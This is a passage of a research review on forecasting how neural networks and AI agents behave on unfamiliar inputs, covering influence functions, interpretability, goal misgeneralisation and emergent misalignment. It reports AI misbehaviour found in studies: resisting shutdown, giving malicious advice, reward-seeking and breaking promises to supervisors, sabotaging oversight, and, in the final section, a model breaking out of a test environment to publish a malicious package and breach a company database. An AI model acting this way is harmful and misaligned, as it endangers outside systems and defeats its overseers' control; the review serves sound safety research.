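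Neural networks also violate the assumption in step 2. Many settings of the weights fit equally well, training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and H may have no inverse. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore adopt a reinterpretation from earlier work, in which the modified formula estimates what would happen if the trained network adjusted to the example while staying close to its current weights and outputs. This differs from retraining, and Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations that occur during training.

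### What they found in language models

The full Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues approximated the Hessian layer by layer and used the approximation to study pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights.

One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant declined to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and another influential text described a man close to death in a desert. Influence was spread over many texts, which suggests that typical outputs don't come from memorising a handful of them.

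Surprisingly, a training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Reversing the order reduced the influence to almost nothing. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training data and covered only some of each network's layers, so they probably missed some influential texts.

### Checking the scores by retraining

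Later tests of the method gave mixed results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly in most of their settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertain convergence, and weight changes that need not produce matching changes in behaviour. The result of retraining also varies with the random seed. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore try to predict how the distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. They recover influence functions as a limiting case without assuming that the loss has a single minimum.

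Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether the texts with high influence scores are the relevant ones. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For each test item that only the model trained on the full data got right, they looked at the ten most influential sentences.

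For sentences like "there are few cars", up to 86% of these ten contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did in the model trained on the most text, though the share was significantly higher in models trained on less. A simple keyword search found sentences with the pattern every time. For facts, the share of the ten was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences among the ten were still relevant. For example, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee could support "the boy hurt himself".

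Facts were also hard to trace because the model often didn't seem to need a sentence that stated them. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the facts that its data supported, and removing the sentences that stated them made it lose only 261. The filter may have missed some sentences, but the model may also have guessed well from related facts.

Such checks take a lot of compute. The retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which also applies influence functions to grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Without these checks, a user has little protection against someone picking whichever method supports the claim they want to make, a risk that *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns about.

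### Forecasting with attribution

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues found that influence scores did predict unfamiliar behaviour. They fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave harmful answers to about 45% of a set of general questions, most of them unrelated to careers. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. The researchers scored each example's influence on these answers, removed a fifth of the examples and trained again.

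| Examples removed | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None, or 20% at random | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |

The scores worked equally well when Paulo and colleagues computed them from only half of the questions, so they carried over to questions not used to compute them. They worked less well for other models than for the one that produced them. Computing them also required answers from a model that already misbehaved, so nobody could have used them as a warning before the first fine-tuning run.

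This predicts the effect of changing the training data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) states the general aim as predicting a model's behaviour under any weighting of its training examples, without retraining. The agency instead has fixed data and a new kind of home to price. Once it has run the model on a villa, it can use influence scores to see how sensitive the predicted price is to each past sale. High sensitivity is a reason for caution, but the scores don't show whether the price is right. In the four-point example, they show that the output at x = 10 depends heavily on the example (2, 11), but not whether that example was a mistake.

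Researchers have mostly used attribution to explain a model's outputs on new inputs after the fact. The word-order result is a partial exception, because it implies a testable forecast that a model that has read a fact in only one order should struggle when a question reverses it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares how the base model represents different texts to examine whether the spread of bad behaviour is surprising given those representations. Developers could make this kind of comparison before fine-tuning, because it doesn't require a misbehaving model.

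## Can a network's internals reveal what it will do on unseen inputs?

Influence scores link a prediction to the training data, while interpretability research studies the trained network's weights and the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Researchers usually test an explanation of these internals by altering part of the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) instead examined networks only on familiar inputs and then forecast their outputs on unfamiliar ones.

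### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules could explain the labels. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data? |
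|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Yes |
| `()))` | False | False | Yes |
| `())(` | True | False | No |

Every nested string has equal counts, so no fourth kind exists. The training data contained only strings on which the two rules agree, so a network could reach perfect accuracy with either one. Each network was then tested on 1,000 strings of the third kind to find out which rule it had learned. Its score was the share it labelled false, so the nesting rule would score 100% and the counting rule 0%.

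The networks had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. Each combination had 15 copies with different random starts or data orders. All 270 networks scored at least 99% on held-out familiar strings, but their scores on unfamiliar strings varied widely, an extreme case of the underspecification described earlier. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 networks scored 0%, and 61 of them had a single layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, scored at least 90%, and three of those scored 100%.

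When Li and colleagues grouped the networks by their answers, clusters formed around the two rules, along with a small third cluster that nobody had designed. Its 18 networks labelled an unfamiliar string true if it began with an opening bracket. This shortcut gets about half of the false familiar strings wrong, so the networks can't have relied on it there, and testing on familiar strings could not have exposed it. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay. The researchers suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others.

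### Heads that track nesting

An attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over positions in the input. Li and colleagues looked at each head's weights at the end of the string, where the network produces its label. They call a bracket a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones in the string up to and including that bracket. In `()))`, the third and fourth brackets are violations. A head separates the violations from the other brackets if its weights on the four brackets are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, or 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The researchers counted a head as tracking nesting if it separated them in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both violations and other brackets.

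None of the one-layer networks had such a head or learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with such a head labelled most of the unfamiliar strings false. However, about a third of the networks that labelled most of these strings false had no such head.

The researchers also tested forecasts on held-out networks. They set aside 120 networks at random in one test, and all the networks with one combination of depth and weight decay in another. The scores are AUROCs for telling networks in the nesting cluster from the others.

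| Basis of the forecast | Random networks held out | One training setting held out |
|---|---|---|
| A head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Depth and weight decay strongly affect which rule a network learns, so someone who has seen how other networks with the same settings turned out can forecast well without looking inside. For settings they haven't seen, such forecasts are little better than chance, but the network's internals still carry some information.

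The second experiment used 79 transformers trained to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are the same word in every training sentence, but they differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first one gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

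In 59 of the 79 networks, Li and colleagues found an attention head that puts more than 0.2 of its weight on the main clause's auxiliary just before the question begins, in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Their precision and recall figures imply that about 45 of those 59 networks mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. The AUROC was 0.76. All 79 networks shared one training recipe and differed almost only in their random seeds, so the recipe could not have been used to predict which ones would follow the rule.

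It is easy to run a network on `())(` and see what it does, so predicting behaviour from a network's internals is mainly useful for inputs that nobody has thought to test. Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance, so they knew what kind of attention head to look for. They acknowledge that such structure is harder to find when the possible behaviours are unknown, and that single heads may matter less in large models.

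### Disabling the heads

The natural explanation for these forecasts is that networks use the heads that track the nesting rule to apply it. Li and colleagues tested this with an ablation that forced every head to spread its weight equally over all earlier positions, which erases any pattern, and then measured accuracy again.

Violation-detecting heads always favour violations. Sign-matching heads favour violations only if the last bracket of the string is a violation, and otherwise favour the remaining brackets. On `())(`, a violation-detecting head picks out the third bracket and a sign-matching head picks out the other three. Ablation lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar strings in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but raised it in networks with sign-matching heads. A sign-matching head was thus a good indicator that a network followed the nesting rule, although the head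 itself made the network follow the rule less closely. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

This reversal appears only if we sort the heads by what they do on unfamiliar strings. Of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings, 25% favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. When heads were sorted by what they do on familiar strings instead, ablation tended to lower accuracy for both types.

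Testing ablation on familiar strings would not have revealed its effects on unfamiliar ones either. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup mechanisms that make up for a lost head on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. In the question-forming networks, ablating the heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

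### Counterfactual simulation

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to use causal mechanisms inside one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to predict whether its answer to a given prompt was correct. One of their five tasks uses prompts like "Anna and Tom were working at the school. Tom decided to give a book to", where the correct continuation is Anna, the name that appears only once.

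Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model reached its answer in the way it usually reaches correct ones.

1. Start from a simple procedure that describes how the model solves familiar prompts. Here the model works out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, and then writes the name in that position.
2. Find where the model stores the position. A search looks for directions in the model's internal numbers such that copying the values along them from one prompt into another changes the answer as the procedure predicts. This step uses only familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
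3. Run the model on a new prompt, perhaps one with Chinese names, and save the values along those directions. Suppose the model answers with the second name. If it followed the procedure, the saved values must stand for "second".
4. Run the model on the familiar prompt about Anna and Tom, but overwrite the values along those directions with the saved ones. If they do stand for "second", the answer should change from Anna to Tom.
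5. Repeat step 4 with other familiar prompts. The more often the answer comes out as predicted, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new prompt was right.

The method assumes that a model uses one systematic procedure for a task it consistently gets right, so an answer produced another way is more suspect.

The other tasks were to judge whether a price lies between two limits, to name the country a city is in, to answer multiple-choice exam questions, and to obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. For each task, Huang and colleagues made two shifted versions that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the task. They compared their method with the model's own confidence and with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows one shift per task. The confidence column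 gives results for the best of four ways to calculate confidence, and the probe uses the model's internal numbers at the last word-piece of the prompt.

| Shift | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: another currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Countries: all examples in the prompt from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
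| Exam questions: a misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUROC in eight of the ten shifted versions, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was largest where researchers best understood the model's procedure. On exam questions, where they knew how the model picks an option but not how it works out the answer, the method was barely better than confidence.

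On the names and price tasks, anyone who can pick out the names or numbers in a prompt can compute the right answer by following the procedure, without looking inside the model. The country task is a more useful demonstration, because knowing that the model retrieves a country and then writes it down doesn't reveal which country is right.

Huang and colleagues didn't have the model's training data, so they defined "out-of-distribution" relative to the prompts on which they had found the mechanism. Chinese names and unusual currency symbols surely occur in the training data of a large language model. The results therefore show that knowledge of a mechanism can carry over from the prompts researchers studied to other prompts, but they are weaker evidence about inputs unlike anything in training.

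### Does the evidence have to be causal?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably indicate how it will behave. Li and colleagues argue that an internal pattern can be a useful sign even if the model doesn't use it to produce its answers, much as a gene linked to red hair can also indicate how a person responds to painkillers.

The two sets of results are compatible, partly because they forecast different things. Li and colleagues forecast which rule a whole network follows by comparing many networks trained on the same task. A by-product of learning the nesting rule is good enough for this if it appears in most networks that learn the rule and few that don't, but finding that out requires training many networks and observing their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues forecast whether one model is right about one prompt.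 They have no population of networks to learn from, so they need another reason to think that a feature matters, and they use its effect on the answer.

Their own data show that a feature's causal role is not enough for it to predict correctness. Some features in the model's early layers strongly affected its answers but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it gets the right answer. Reading causal features also did not always help ordinary probes. On Chinese names, a probe on the causal feature had an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.54 for a probe on unrelated parts of the model. When the researchers reworded the names task, the causal probe scored 0.67 and the other probe 0.75.

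Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, combine elements of both approaches. They compare whole networks, but by their circuits, the small sets of units and connections that produce a given behaviour. For an image classifier, they extract one circuit per class in each of several image styles, and calculate

score = average similarity of same-class circuits − average similarity of different-class circuits

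If circuits for the same class have an average similarity of 0.8 across styles, and circuits for different classes have 0.3, the score is 0.5. The score falls if the network recognises dogs differently in sketches than in photographs, or if its circuit for dogs in sketches resembles its circuit for horses in photographs.

Across 48 networks tested on PACS, a collection of seven kinds of object in four styles, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on unfamiliar styles. The correlation was 0.58 for CKA, a standard measure that compares activations instead of circuits. The score is defined by comparing circuits across styles, so the user needs images in more than one style, although Banerjee and colleagues describe the method as needing only the trained weights. They also prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of styles grows, provided that networks with higher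 accuracy on unfamiliar styles always have higher scores. They support this condition with experiments but don't prove it.

### Explanations that fit only their own data

People can't follow millions of numbers at once, so most explanations of a network describe a simplified version of it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the simplified version still matches the original when the inputs change.

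In one study, researchers trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the networks by taking the numbers that determine the second layer's attention and keeping only the few directions along which those numbers vary most. With four directions left, the simplified networks gave almost exactly the same predictions as the originals on familiar bracket structures. On unseen structures the originals stayed almost perfect, but the simplified networks often gave different answers, so someone who studied only the simplified networks would have underestimated how well the originals generalize.

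Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. Friedman and colleagues replaced each attention pattern with one that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. The simplified networks matched the originals on every test except strings nested more deeply than in training, where they did slightly better.

The gap also appeared in networks trained on Java to predict the next character of code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had already occurred in the program. Simplifying one attention head that seems to copy such words left 75% of the predictions unchanged in Java, and as few as 61% in the other languages.

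One cause is that the choice of directions depends on the data. A feature that varies little across the sample drops out of the simplified version, even if the network needs it for harder inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When only the two strongest directions were kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

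Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. These are small networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, which researchers hope people can interpret. The dictionary depends on the text researchers ran through the model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for refusing requests that was found on text in chat format but failed to carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

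Probes can fail even more abruptly when prompts are reworded. On the names task, the probe that Huang and colleagues trained on the last word-piece of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar prompts and 0.44 on reworded ones, which is below chance.

There is some evidence that a network's features can keep their meaning on inputs far from the data on which researchers found them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports that features of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, found using only text, also responded to images. One feature responded both to general discussion of security vulnerabilities and to insecure code. The paper calls these observations very preliminary and warns against inferring much from them.

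### A visual illusion for a language model

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails. They used their understanding of the mechanism to design an input that would disrupt it. The model can't determine where a line should end just by counting tokens, because tokens vary in length.

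The researchers found that the model keeps a running count of the characters in the current line and estimates the line width from earlier lines. Some attention heads compare the two numbers to detect that the end of the line is near. The model then breaks the line if the next word is too long for the remaining space. To check this account, the researchers replaced the internal values for one character count with those for another, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

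The heads involved in counting normally attend to the previous line break. When Gurnee and colleagues ran a wider range of text through the model, they noticed that these heads sometimes attended to the symbols "@@" instead. These symbols mark the start of a section in files that list changes to computer code, where it could make sense to start counting from them. The researchers predicted that "@@" would also draw the heads' attention in ordinary prose. They inserted it into a passage at a point where the model had given a line break a probability of 0.79, keeping the length of the line the same. The heads then attended to "@@" as well, and the model no longer predicted the break.

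As a control, the researchers inserted 180 pairs of characters at the same places. Most pairs made a line break somewhat less likely but left it as the top prediction. A few badly disrupted the prediction, and most of those were symbols from code, such as ">>". Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention disrupted the prediction more, which supports the proposed explanation.

The researchers predicted the direction of the effect but not its size, and most of the tests used a single passage. They had already observed that the heads respond to "@@" in code, so they were extending a known response to a new setting. Even so, they predicted a specific error on an input they had not yet tried, and a list of ordinary test passages would probably not have included that input.

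### Prediction as the test of an explanation

In 2026 several researchers argued that explanations of a network's internals should be judged by how well they predict its behavior on unseen inputs. Lee and colleagues give the example of an invented translation model with a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word for a doctor. If all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron might stand for "doctor" or for "man". The model is biased only if the neuron stands for "doctor". Finding out which it stands for requires a sentence unlike those in the data, such as one about a female doctor.

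They ask that explanations be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of method meets all three standards, and that attention patterns meet none. The held-out forecasts by Li and colleagues are evidence against that verdict on prediction, at least for small networks.

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific test, using new inputs that leave the supposed mechanism intact but break the shortcuts that could produce the same answers. They cite work in which neurons of the language model BERT seemed to encode simple concepts, partly because the researchers had looked at a narrow set of texts. They also point out that sparse autoencoders can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything.

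In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) announce a competition in which entrants receive a model and an olympiad-level mathematics problem it has solved. They must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions of the problem, for example with different numbers. The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the model's internal activations was right about 58% of the time, with a spread of 7.5 points between test splits. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right about 69% of the time, with a spread of 10 points.

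## Can we foresee how language models and agents will act in new situations?

The estate agency's model returns a price, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent takes a series of actions itself, such as moving through a game, writing code or logging in to a website. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher rewards.

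In an unfamiliar situation, an agent can become incompetent, or it can keep its skills and use them for the wrong purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. They think it might be more dangerous, because a capable agent can do more damage than an incompetent one. Ordinary improvements to the agent may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a faulty idea of what earns reward, better knowledge of how its actions affect the world lets it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

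### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known early demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still got past the obstacles to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

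On every training level, moving right and going to the coin had earned the same reward, so the two goals were as hard to tell apart as the counting and nesting rules were on familiar brackets.

The success rate can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a rerun with 100,000 training levels in which the trained agent got the coin about 59% of the time in the test. But a baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time, because a character that heads for the end of a level often runs into the coin on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect better dodging.

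Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved a lot when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in new levels.

It was harder to say which wrong goal the agent had learned. The training method used two networks, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times. The two networks had trained together on the same levels but learned different substitutes for the coin.

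People had foreseen this type of failure. Langosco and colleagues took two of their other experiments from proposals made in 2019 and 2020. They also expected an agent to learn substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal, but this doesn't always let us predict which substitute it will learn. An agent that had learned to find yellow diagonal lines in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although the reward had not favoured colour over shape.

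### Insecure code and old bird names

Pretraining gives a language model many possible ways to behave, and a short round of fine-tuning can change which of them appear. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on insecure code written in response to 6,000 coding requests, none of which asked for insecurity. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts, the models then gave malicious advice and expressed harmful preferences on questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Paulo and colleagues later studied it with bad career advice.

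Betley and colleagues used two controls, secure code and insecure code presented as teaching material. Neither produced the same effect. The second control also contained the flaws, so they can't be the whole cause.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it after training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

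| Training | Effect on the 44 questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice in one subject | Broad misalignment |
| Correct advice in one subject | None |
| Wrong advice, model without safety training | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards wrong answers | Broad misalignment |
| Cheating on real coding tasks | None, but more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests |

The amount of bad data needed also varied. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% was bad. Wang and colleagues also cite a model with 14 billion weights that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after similar training.

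Betley and colleagues had not expected their result, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. In a follow-up published in December 2025, the researchers used harmless training data. They trained a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit, and it began to answer other questions like a person of that century. It asserted, for example, that a woman's place is in the home.

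Researchers proposed explanations for emergent misalignment after the fact. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) contrasts two of them. On one account, the training data are evidence about who wrote them, and the model shifts towards that kind of author on every topic. On the other, fine-tuning changes parts of the network that also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. The paper also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse. This fits the first account well, because someone who gives bad advice on five subjects is more likely to be malicious than someone who gives it on one.

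The first account also explains the bird names, but only in hindsight. From the same data, a model could have learned to use old names for birds and change nothing else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause as unresolved, because researchers have tested each explanation on different data and models, so the results don't show which is right.

### Persona features as a warning

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o.

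1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's internal numbers for pretraining text, which gave a dictionary of 2.1 million features.
2. They ran the 44 questions through the model before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's internal numbers to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models to see whether their answers improved. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects.
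4. They read the texts on which these ten were most active.

The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that the model learns such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens them because such characters would give wrong answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

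The toxic persona feature gave a kind of early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the 44 questions. It was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% too but was more deceptive in other tests. The second result is more impressive because the feature had been discovered through a different failure.

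However, the researchers found the feature using models that already misbehaved and questions known to expose the misbehavior. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic features were among the top 100. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would have had to pick them out of that list. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy, and that longer training might change a model too much for this method to work.

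Passing the 44 questions is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1% by training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated this kind of repair on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. Misalignment fell sharply on the standard questions, but some remained when the prompt resembled the original coding data.

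### What the grader wants

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses an automatic grader to score each answer. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These look the same in training as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, just as heading for the coin looks the same as heading for the end of the level when the coin is always there.

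Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to separate them. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. In one set, the grader prefers some feature of the answers and the developer prefers its opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader prefers it − rate of the feature when the developer prefers it

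They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Articles state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Articles state that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
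|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest if it had learned the opposite. A model could therefore do well on an honesty test that resembled graded training and still be dishonest elsewhere. In tests of harmless coding habits, the gap between the two cases also tended to grow during training, though by amounts that varied between tests.

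The researchers checked the method on models whose aims they knew. A summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that they trained three models to please the user, the grader or the developer, and that on short programming tasks each model favoured the party it was trained to please. For an open model trained to cheat on tests, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

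The o3 results come from unreleased versions, so the percentages don't describe the product people used. In the early version, both sets of invented articles also reduced promise-breaking, probably because they made honesty a more prominent topic.

Training a model to cheat does not always cause bad behavior as widespread as training it on insecure code does. Astral Codex Ten describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. The model cheated often, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary version on requests unrelated to hacking or grading. However, it would help with harmful requests when it was told in a prompt that it would be graded and a grader was visible.

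### Predicting which traits spread

Some researchers now treat traits in reinforcement learning as biologists treat traits in a population. In the simplest form of the Price equation, from evolutionary biology,

change in average trait = covariance(growth factor, trait) / average growth factor

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and one round of training multiplies the weight of those answers by 1.2 and leaves the others unchanged. The covariance between flattery and the growth factor is 0.05 and the average growth factor is 1.1, so the share of flattering answers rises by 0.05/1.1, or about 4.5 percentage points. This can happen even if flattery is not part of the reward, as long as flattering answers tend to score higher for some other reason.

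*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this on an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality score, and each trait was only correlated with that score. Positively correlated traits became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer, as the equation predicts. The paper then applies the same equation to small language models.

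The developers of a model called Beam used a related formula to make forecasts before reinforcement learning began. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training raises the logarithm of a behaviour's weight by

κη · π · Ā

where π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage in reward over other answers to the same prompt, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. With κη = 1 and an advantage of 0.5, a behaviour found in 20% of answers gains about 10% in weight per batch, and one found in 1% gains 0.5%. The developers fitted the constant to one training run and compared the formula's predictions with the actual gains in reward for several targets. Forecasts that used both prevalence and advantage were more accurate than forecasts from prevalence alone.

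Van der Weij and colleagues present a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they report checking it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

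More varied training may favor reward-seeking. If 1,000 batches are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is useful in 100 batches, while the habit of working out what the grader wants can be useful in all 1,000. A toy model in *Physics of RL* supports the same hypothesis, since reward-seeking in that model can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough. This is awkward for developers, because more varied levels fixed the CoinRun agent. The o3 results fit the hypothesis but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run instead of runs with different amounts of variety.

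All these formulas need someone to name and measure a trait first. The Beam formula also gives a gain of zero for any behaviour that never appears in the sampled answers, so it can't forecast a behaviour that first appears in a new situation.

### When the simulation was real

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model was instructed to find a secret on a fictional company's machine and told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

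In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of the same model the data that the model had received, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reached that judgement in its reasoning after only about one in every 100 of its actions. The model could recognise the real internet, but the preceding text had suppressed that ability, so testing it on separate examples would have given the wrong forecast.

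The researchers also reran the model from points in the incident with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real changed what the model wrote but did not significantly change what it did. A line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route every time. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after the reminder.

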